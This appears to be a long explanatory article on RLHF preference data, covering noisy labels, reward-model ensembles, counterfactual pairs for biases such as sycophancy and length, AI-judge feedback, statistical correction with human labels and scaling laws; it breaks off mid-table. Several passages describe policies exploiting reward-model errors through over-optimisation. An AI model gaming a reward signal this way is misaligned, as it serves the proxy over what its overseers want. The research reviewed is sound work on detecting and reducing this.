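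Developers can also try to repair the dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the models' scores for each answer. In about 25% of the training pairs, the answer the rater had rejected got the higher average score, even though the models had been trained on the rater's label. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

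To check the vote, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate set of comparisons and sorted them by the ten models' average margin. GPT-4 agreed with the original rater on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The researchers also trained new reward models, each on one tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. They found that reversing the labels with clearly negative margins and smoothing the ambiguous ones made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final model.

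The vote can mark valid labels as wrong because it measures how unusual a label is. Reward models in the memorisation experiments had trouble predicting when raters would prefer a short answer or a refusal. A vote would put many of those choices in the "incorrect" group, along with the choices of raters who prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists. GPT-4's agreement is weak evidence that the vote is right, since GPT-4 may have the same biases as the majority.

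Relabelling can also amplify a shared bias more than the robust loss does. In the length example, the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the labels. Reward models trained on those labels will tend to favour length, so their vote could flip the other 40% and leave every label favouring the longer answer.

The vote can also miss real errors, because all ten models had trained on the pairs they judged and may have memorised some wrong labels. Scoring each pair with models that never trained on it would avoid this. Before reversing any labels, a developer can have a second person judge a sample of the suspect pairs without seeing the first label. If the second rater often agrees with the first, the suspect pairs reflect a minority taste or a difficult kind of question.

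### Ensembles of reward models

Tuning can also use several reward models, so that a policy can't exploit one model's mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the models' scores. Suppose five reward models score one answer 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.5, where the 4.5 is a mistake, and all five score another answer 2.3.

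| Combined score | Answer with the mistaken score | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Lowest | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The average still rewards the mistake, while the two cautious rules favour the other answer.

In the experiment, a larger reward model supplied the preference labels in place of people, and the researchers flipped 25% of them. They trained five small reward models on the same data for five epochs each, so the test combined noisy labels with heavy repetition. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the five models' scores led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules for combining the scores did not. The ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over a typical single reward model, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean.

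With PPO, the cautious rules combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited the policy's improvement.

An ensemble of reward models only helps where its members disagree. If all five models in an ensemble add 0.4 to the score of a longer answer, the average and the lowest score both rise by 0.4 and the variance stays the same. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found such shared errors in practice, and policies exploited them despite the ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, tuning converges on the policy that is optimal for the biased average.

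Greater variety among the reward models in an ensemble helps somewhat. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results when the reward models came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Most developers can't afford to pretrain several models for this purpose, but they could build reward models on different public ones. Every reward model would still learn the preferences that the raters share.

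### Pairs that differ only in the unwanted trait

To remove a shared bias, a developer has to add information that the labels lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first measured each bias with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ as little as possible except in one trait. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions keeps side effects of rewriting out of the measured bias.

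For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four public reward models and three AI judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time across the traits, and more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer was the preferred one 54.4% of the time, so a slight imbalance may have been enough to teach the models a much stronger preference.

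As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither answer showed the trait and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, leaving the other answer marked as preferred. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The reward models learned that the trait tends to appear in rejected answers, which offsets the original imbalance.

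On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between reward models and people in how often they chose the version with the trait fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. By contrast, balancing the data for length had left Singhal's reward model barely better than guessing.

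The averages hide large differences between traits:

| Trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

The results for lists and sycophancy got slightly worse. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy rather less, so training against these traits moved the models away from human preferences. With 100 pairs per trait, changes of 3 to 5 points could also be due to chance.

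Measuring the bias first would prevent most of this overcorrection. A developer could also show people pairs that differ only in the trait and train on the share who preferred each version. If people split evenly on length, the target would be a tie, and if 70% prefer lists, the reward model would learn a moderate preference for lists. These people need to be different from the original raters or have clearer instructions, because otherwise they may repeat the bias.

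Bharadwaj and colleagues did not tune a policy against the corrected reward models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a finished model. Their method also works only for biases the developer already knows about. Comparing features of winning and losing answers can suggest biases to correct, but a developer would not have thought to write counterfactual pairs about goblins.

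### Which method for which problem?

| Problem | Methods that address it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips, one pass over the data | Robust DPO, or the same correction for a reward model | Enlarges shared biases, and needs a good estimate of the flip rate |
| Overconfidence from repeated passes over single labels | Conservative DPO, iterative data smoothing | Weakens sound preferences |
| Close calls with several votes per pair | DPO-PRO, or training on the vote shares | Costs some quality when labels are mostly sound |
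| Errors concentrated in certain pairs | Dr. DPO, PORT, or a reward-model vote followed by human checks | Suppresses hard examples and minority tastes |
| Errors particular to one reward model | Ensemble using the lowest score or a variance penalty | Misses errors that all members share |
| Known bias that raters share | Counterfactual pairs | Overcorrects if nobody measures the bias first |
| Unknown bias that raters share | None of these until someone identifies it | Robust losses and relabelling can make it stronger |
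| Real differences of opinion | Reward models that represent the spread of preferences | Noise corrections treat the minority as mistaken |

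## Can AI feedback stretch a small set of human labels?

AI feedback can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed to train a reward model, especially if people check the pairs that AI judges tend to get wrong. It replaces far fewer human labels when a developer wants to measure what people prefer, because measuring the AI judge's error requires human labels.

Developers combine AI feedback with human labels in four main ways. An AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers, can label new pairs. A model can also write new answers to compare. Human labels can guide the judge or correct its results. A program called a router can send only the hard pairs to people and the rest to the judge.

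Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a form of AI labelling. People still judged helpfulness, but a model judged harmlessness against a list of written principles. The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Google researchers tested it on summarisation and dialogue in 2023.

### How Skywork cleaned 40 million comparisons

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, in which the company Skywork AI gathered 40 million existing comparisons from over 40 public sources. Language models had written prompts or answers in more than 99% of them. The comparisons already had labels, so the task was to find out which ones to trust.

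Language models first described each pair: the kind of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. People then labelled a "gold" set with the help of these descriptions, search engines and other language models, though they had to make the final decision themselves. AI judges labelled a separate "silver" set. The team then repeated three steps eight times, covering about a million pairs:

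1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. Use each gold pair to look up similar pairs that nobody has checked. Take eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently it got it right (four at 60% confidence, one at 90%).
3. Show the AI judges the gold pairs most like each new pair, as worked examples, and have several judges vote on the new label.

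The second stage covered the other 39 million or so pairs without any new human labels. Two reward models filtered them, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on gold pairs. An existing label could stay if it matched the output of the gold model and of either the other reward model or the AI judges. Where the best reward model's output contradicted a label, the judges decided, again with gold pairs as examples. About 26 million pairs remained. Cohere's recipe for Command A kept disputed comparisons but moved them to an earlier stage of training.

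Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. The real number may be much lower, because they also report 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That would be one human label for every 330 to 500 comparisons in the pool. At their estimate of 10 to 70 cents per label, the labels would have cost $8,000 to $84,000.

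The largest of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, with 70 billion. When the team reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs to the training data, the average rose to 88.6.

### What the human labels contributed

Adding more preference pairs without curating them barely helped. With an early version of the data, a reward model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than the one trained on the small seed set, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model.

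To isolate the effect of human guidance, the team repeated the first stage's filtering with only AI judges and a reward model. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Treatment of the data | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI-only filtering | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| AI-only filtering, with rejected labels reversed and kept | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filtering | 71.0 | 79.0 |
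| Human-guided filtering, with rejected labels reversed and kept | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The two versions that only filtered both started at 71.0 and finished 4.8 points apart, which is probably a fairer estimate of what human guidance added than the gap Liu and colleagues emphasise. They compare the full recipe with the AI-only versions and find a gap of eight to nine points, but the full recipe was already 2.5 points ahead on the seed data.

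That guidance came partly from AI. In a test limited to the first round, the team compared three ways of having people label the same kinds of pairs. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also saw the AI-written descriptions, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. In a similar test, AI judges working alone added 0.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from people who could look up facts or have a model run the code.

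The judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time at large scale, and today's judges would probably need less help.

The gold labels also cover some kinds of preference better than others. Annotators prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs when they could not decide which response was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences. A small set of such labels can help a lot with code and factual questions, but it provides little evidence of whether people want a warm or a brisk reply.

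Even after curation, many labels remain doubtful. When people checked a sample from the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and 92% of those the filters had reversed. If the 86% rate holds for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the labels, though some of that disagreement would be ordinary differences between raters.

### Sending only the hard pairs to people

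Skywork's method looks for pairs like those the reward model gets wrong, and a router goes further by reserving human labels for such pairs. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset, then trained a reward model on those labels and sorted the pairs by margin. A large positive margin suggested that GPT-4o's label was right, and a strongly negative one suggested that it was wrong, so the method reversed the labels with the most negative margins. People labelled pairs from the next part of the list, where the margins were weaker evidence of a mistake.

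The researchers trained the next reward model on the human labels plus the AI labels with the highest margins, then repeated the process. To reduce the labeling needed, they ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest.

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | OpenAI's Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the training set | 161,000 | 93,000 |
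| Share with human labels | 6% (about 9,700) | 7% (about 6,500) |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy after routing | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| DPO win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| DPO win rate, routed labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| DPO win rate, human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against the model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

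However, Xu and colleagues had altered the "human" labels in this experiment. They first trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions (25% in Anthropic's data and 20% in OpenAI's) and treated the result as the truth throughout. Their simulated rater therefore had preferences that a reward model was already known to be able to learn. This helps explain how accuracy reached 88% on Reddit summaries, even though real raters' agreement suggests a ceiling between 72% and 83%.

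Real raters would probably have to label more than 6–7% of the pairs. Xu and colleagues say they reversed labels because human errors get mixed up with the hard pairs that their method selects. A developer who sends pairs to real people would have the same problem, because raters slip or disagree on those same hard pairs.

Routing also relies on heavy repetition. The researchers put four copies of each human label into the training data and trained for two epochs, so the reward model saw each label eight times. When they removed the extra copies and also kept doubtful AI labels, five rounds of human labelling gave 75.8% accuracy on Anthropic's data, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. Eight copies of each label did worse than four, particularly in later rounds, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

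A router can't catch errors that the judge makes confidently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to do the same and give those pairs wide margins, so the router won't send them to people. Xu and colleagues do have people check a few high-margin pairs, but less than 0.1% of the data. On Anthropic's set that is at most 161 pairs, which is enough to reveal a judge that has misunderstood the task but too few to reveal one that is off by a few points.

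### Correcting an AI average with human labels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer answers in style A to answers in style B. A thousand human labels would give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (√(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.016). A hundred thousand labels from an AI judge would reduce that to 0.16 points, but the judge may favour style A by 5 points more than people do, and the standard error would not reflect that bias. To measure it, the developer can have people label a random sample of the pairs that the judge has labelled.

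The developer can use both. The judge labels 100,000 pairs and picks style A 58.0% of the time. It also labels the thousand pairs that people judged, where it picks style A 57.5% of the time and people pick it 52.5% of the time. Subtracting the 5-point gap from the judge's average gives 53.0%:

$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{58.0}_{\text{AI, all pairs}} - \big(\underbrace{57.5}_{\text{AI, shared pairs}} - \underbrace{52.5}_{\text{people, shared pairs}}\big) = 53.0$$

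This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It removes the judge's bias on average, however large, as long as the shared pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs. The estimate improves on the human average of 52.5% because the judge picked style A slightly less often on the shared pairs than on the rest, so the shared pairs probably favoured style A a little less than usual.

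The correction has an error of its own. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives a formula for yes-or-no labels, which amounts to this:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - g^2}{n}$$

Here p is how often the judge picks style A, N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of shared pairs, d is how often the judge and people disagree on them, and g is the gap between their averages. If the judge and people agree 80% of the time, d is 0.2 and g is 0.05. The first term is about 0.000002 and the second about 0.0002, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The AI labels reduce the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.4, and the developer could have achieved the same reduction with about 250 more human labels.

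### Why more AI labels can't replace human ones

A million more AI labels would shrink only the first term, which is already tiny. The second term depends on how well the developer knows the judge's bias, and only human labels provide that information.

The plain correction can make the estimate worse than using human labels alone. On an evenly split question, human labels alone give a variance of 0.25/n, and the correction raises it if the judge disagrees with people more than about 25% of the time. A judge that matched people 73% of the time, as often as InstructGPT's raters matched one another, would exceed that limit. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by applying only part of the adjustment, and less of it when the judge is less informative. In the example, it would apply about 60%, giving an estimate of 52.8% with a standard error of 1.3 points.

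Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels a study still needs. If it would take n* human labels to reach some level of precision without a judge, then with unlimited AI labels it takes at least n*(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. For a yes-or-no question with an even split and an unbiased judge, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. The table shows what 1,000 human labels are worth with unlimited AI labels and the best weighting:

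| Agreement between judge and people | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 70% | 1.4 points | 1,190 |
| 80% | 1.3 points | 1,560 |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 2,780 |
| 95% | 0.7 points | 5,260 |

An AI judge can realistically agree with people 80% of the time. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did so over 80% of the time in a 2023 test, about as often as two people agreed with each other. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends that the squared correlation between the AI's labels and people's (ρ²) be at least 0.4. In its simulations, adding AI labels at that level made a set of human labels as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. For a yes/no question with evenly split answers, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to about 82% agreement.

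A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a small bias, because the disagreements may all go the same way. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, 2024) show that a judge with 80% agreement can have a bias of up to 20 percentage points. They also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is scoring, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their tests, larger savings were rare and came only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

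An uncorrected judge can rank better models lower. Suppose a judge grades factual questions and is wrong about some of the answers. When a better model gets one of those questions right, the judge marks it wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that if several models each know everything the judge knows and more, and the questions have only two possible answers, the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Developers face this risk whenever they use an older model to label a newer one's answers.

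Prediction-powered inference uses the judge as it is, while Skywork used human labels to improve it, so these limits don't contradict Skywork's results. When Skywork's judges relabelled the gold pairs that had objective answers, they matched the original labels 75% of the time on their own and 93% with human curation and similar gold pairs as examples. If a judge improved that much on an evenly split question, 1,000 human labels would be worth about 3,800 instead of 1,300. But the developer would need a fresh sample of human labels for the correction, because a judge appears more accurate than it is on labels it has already seen.

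Prediction-powered inference also works for some kinds of training. Its guarantee covers logistic regression, which includes a Bradley–Terry model that scores answers on a few fixed features, such as length and formatting. A developer could use it to estimate how much people care about length. The guarantee doesn't extend to a neural reward model. In either case, the correction only makes the AI labels better match the raters' judgments, so the result still reflects any quirks the raters have.

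### The quirks of AI judges

AI judges tend to favour their own writing. Xu and colleagues say this is why they chose Claude to judge models trained on GPT-4o's labels. The reward models that Malik and colleagues tested similarly tended to favour text from their own base models.

In reinforcement learning, one policy writes all the answers, so an AI judge can't favour a related model over others. It can still give higher scores to the answers that sound most like its own, and the policy will drift towards that style. Human labels on the same pairs would reveal this bias, but a second judge from the same family might not.

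A related problem, preference leakage, occurs when the judge that tests a model is the same as, or related to, the one that supplied its training data. If GPT-4o labels the comparisons and then grades the tuned model, a good grade may only mean that the model has learned GPT-4o's preferences. It helps to use a judge from another company or to pool judges from several, as Skywork did, but neither removes preferences that the judges share. Because AI judges tend to prefer long answers, Xu and colleagues also told Claude to reward concise ones.

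AI scores can look more precise than they are. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, the ratings fell into only three groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A developer who treats a 9 as clearly better than a 7 may be training on noise.

### When models also write the answers

Asking a strong model to write the preferred answers seems like an easy way to get more comparisons. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that it can backfire in safety training. They used DPO to tune six models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The prompts stayed the same while the source of the answers changed:

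| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Safety after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own best answer, as scored by a reward model | The model's own worst answer | Best |
| The best answer from a pool of 6 or 11 models | The worst answer from the same pool | Intermediate |
| An answer from GPT-4o or a larger open model | The model's own answer | Worst |

To measure safety, the researchers gave each tuned model 100 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o grade the replies. On five general benchmarks, the source of the answers made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 0.58 whether it was tuned on the original labelled pairs, GPT-4o's answers or its own.

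The likely reason is that a model can tell GPT-4o's answers from its own by their style. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, much too fast for the model to have learned what makes an answer safe. A simple classifier could also easily separate preferred from rejected answers, and the easier this was, the less safe the tuned models tended to be. Reward models also relied on these differences in style on PRISM.

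The problem is pairing answers from different sources, rather than AI authorship itself. Preferred answers from the original safety dataset also worked badly when the researchers paired them with the model's own answers, while the safest models were trained entirely on AI-written text. Counterfactual pairs, in which a model rewrites an answer to change one trait, come close to having a single source.

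The experiment used only 100 prompts, so a measured failure rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, though the same pattern appeared in all three model families. Multiple-choice benchmarks may also miss changes in how a model answers open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval, which tests such requests, Sun and colleagues found that several weaker models learned more from borrowed pairs than from their own.

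### Are AI judges more consistent and easier to audit?

Supporters of AI feedback reply that people have quirks too, and that an AI judge's quirks are at least stable and visible. The first claim has some support, since people who compared two ChatGPT answers a second time after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time. A developer can run an AI judge on the same pair many times for a few cents and take the majority, as Skywork did.

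Skywork's relabelling test is the closest thing to direct evidence, since it compared people and AI judges on the same gold pairs:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar gold pairs | 93% | 84% |

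The figures show agreement with the original gold labels. By this measure, AI judges were more reliable than unaided people only when the judges had human guidance. The test somewhat favours the AI judges, because the people who made the gold labels had used AI tools and AI-written guidelines. Any quirk those tools shared with the judges would count as agreement.

Consistency is no protection against bias either, since a judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with itself perfectly.

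The claim that AI judges are easier to audit than human raters is supported more by argument than by experiments. A developer can swap the order of two answers, change one word or hide which model wrote them, and see at once whether the judge's choice changes. Running the same test on people requires recruiting and paying new raters, and last year's raters may no longer be available. If the AI judge has a quirk, the developer can rewrite its instructions and relabel the whole dataset overnight.

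But this kind of audit shows only that the judge responds to a feature such as length, not whether it responds more than people do. Finding that out requires asking people to judge the same pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Those people also need to work without the judge's help, or they may approve its mistakes.

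## How much preference data is enough, and how should a labelling budget be spent?

How much preference data is enough depends on what it is for. If a developer wants a reward model to predict raters' choices, the data is sufficient once accuracy on held-out comparisons levels off or approaches the limit set by disagreement among raters. A developer who only wants a better policy may need less. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models that matched the policy helped it about equally despite very different benchmark scores. Extra labels that only raised those scores would therefore have done little for the policy, though they would have helped more with best-of-N sampling.

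Representing a small group can take far more data. Suppose nurses supply 5% of 10,000 comparisons, and the developer wants to know whether they prefer answers that state a dose or answers that refer the user to a pharmacist. If one pair in ten differs in this way, only 50 of the nurses' labels are relevant, and the margin of error is about 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 400 relevant labels, or 80,000 comparisons collected in the same way. If the developer recruited nurses and showed them only such pairs, 400 comparisons would be enough.

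### What another doubling adds

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points to accuracy on held-out comparisons, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. At a dollar per label, going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons costs $8,000, while going from 64,000 to 128,000 costs $64,000 for the same 1.1 points, if the trend continues.

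The gain from each doubling of the data depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues measured it on four public datasets and found the largest average gains on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where they ranged from 2.4 to 4.7 points depending on the model. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling. There is also no fixed dataset size at which accuracy stops rising. Shen and colleagues note that Meta's reward models were still improving with 2.9 million comparisons.

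Those gains are for test comparisons of the same kind as the training data. On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, adding more of the same data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The dataset's content mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback was the best of the four for chat at every size, and SafeRLHF was the best for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

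More data helped Malik and colleagues too, but size wasn't all that mattered. Their Skywork set beat the Tulu set, which is more than three times as large, and the two together did best:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data increases the number of comparisons by 30%, yet it raised the scores by 3 to 10 points, probably because the two sets improve different skills. With the Tulu 3 SFT model as the starting point, the Tulu data gave a score of 74.3 on spotting factual errors, compared with 62.9 for Skywork. On recognising answers that keep to the question, Skywork gave 93.7, compared with 71.3 for Tulu. These scores are the best of several runs for each combination, so small differences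 mean little.

### Fifteen million forum votes

The largest public test of scale used votes that cost nothing to collect. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange that had received different numbers of votes. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for one pass over 15 million of these pairs, then tested them on three kinds of comparison.

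With more data, the models steadily got better at catching answers that contained planted errors or went off topic. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving but the smallest didn't. On matters of taste, more data did not help models of any size. The loss soon stopped falling, and on some tests it rose.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of this. Early in training, their models got 82% of comparisons right when people had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose when the shorter answer was preferred and held steady when the longer one was, so the models relied less on length. But the test labels from Chatbot Arena visitors and from GPT-4 favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers, and a reward model that had stopped rewarding length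 scored lower against those labels.

When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but extra data still didn't help. StackExchange users may simply have different tastes from the test raters. If so, training on another 15 million votes would only improve the model's predictions of what StackExchange users like.

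The forum votes were more useful as preparation. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three smaller preference datasets, with and without the forum votes first. The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter versions predicted the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors, after an adjustment for style:

| Preference dataset | Comparisons | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|
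| HelpSteer2 | About 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | About 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | About 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Training on forum votes first improved results with the smallest dataset more than replacing that dataset with one 14 times as large. Careful labelling may partly explain why HelpSteer2 almost matched UltraFeedback, since several trained raters labelled each HelpSteer2 pair. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

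### From accuracy to a better policy

Accuracy doesn't show how far a developer can safely tune a policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by having a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against them, and used the gold model to measure the true gain R. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

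$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first term is the improvement, and the second is the growing loss from the reward model's errors. In best-of-N sampling, the true gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

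The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but the researchers found no such clean pattern for the amount of data. More comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

They also checked whether small datasets did worse only because the model received too few updates. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the true score, while one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. The gold model's labels always favoured the answer it scored higher, so there were no random labelling errors for the extra epochs to reinforce.

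The threshold of 2,000 probably doesn't hold for current models. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier learned to predict preferences from a language model's internal activations, then labelled many more pairs for training. The tuned models began to improve once the classifier had about 100 labels. With 500, the method matched DPO trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. A developer with only a few hundred labels may do better by training a classifier first, though any quirk it learns will spread to every pair it labels.

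### The square-root-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the law for data size that Gao and colleagues had not found. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting model. Their theorem puts a ceiling on how much the policy's average true reward can rise:

$$\text{gain} \leq s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

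Here s is the standard deviation of the answers' true rewards, and p is the chance that an answer is a candidate for a given prompt.

The proof combines two limits. The first comes from the KL budget, which restricts how far shifting a policy's probabilities can raise its expected reward above that of an average answer. If true rewards follow a bell curve, a standard inequality gives gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2 for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/s minimises the right-hand side, so the gain is at most s√(2K).

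The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. This slow growth is why the limit contains the square root of a logarithm.

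With enough data and a large enough KL budget, a policy's gain can come within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. To achieve this with M comparisons, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare each pair once. For 10,000 comparisons, that means 141 answers. Each answer is then in 140 comparisons, so ranking the answers by how often they won identifies a nearly best one even if some labels are wrong.

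The theorem assumes each answer's reward is independent of the others, so a label on one answer gives no information about similar ones. A real reward model generalises, so from 1,000 comparisons it can learn that people dislike rambling and apply this to answers no rater saw. The ceiling is therefore a result about a simplified problem, and the evidence that it applies to language models has to come from experiments.

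### The test from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. A small language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these answers to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, going through the data once. They used each trained model to pick the best of N answers to new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest score the 70-billion-parameter model gave those picks at any N.

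For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. In a second version of the experiment, the stand-in rater chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The √(log M) curve then explained slightly less of the variation, 95.1%, but gains still grew in the same slow way.

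The experiment can't establish the exact formula, though. A curve based on plain log M fitted almost as well as the square-root version with noise-free labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy ones (95.4%). Both curves flatten similarly over this range. However, the square-root version predicted significantly better for the larger reward models with noise-free labels.

The number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from two at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest, so the curve may reflect the value of additional prompts as much as that of additional labels. The researchers also chose each peak using the true scores, which a developer doesn't have, so the results show what is attainable with perfect knowledge of when to stop.

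Ignoring the constants, the law gives these ceilings relative to 10,000 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Attainable gain | Matching KL budget | Matching N in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
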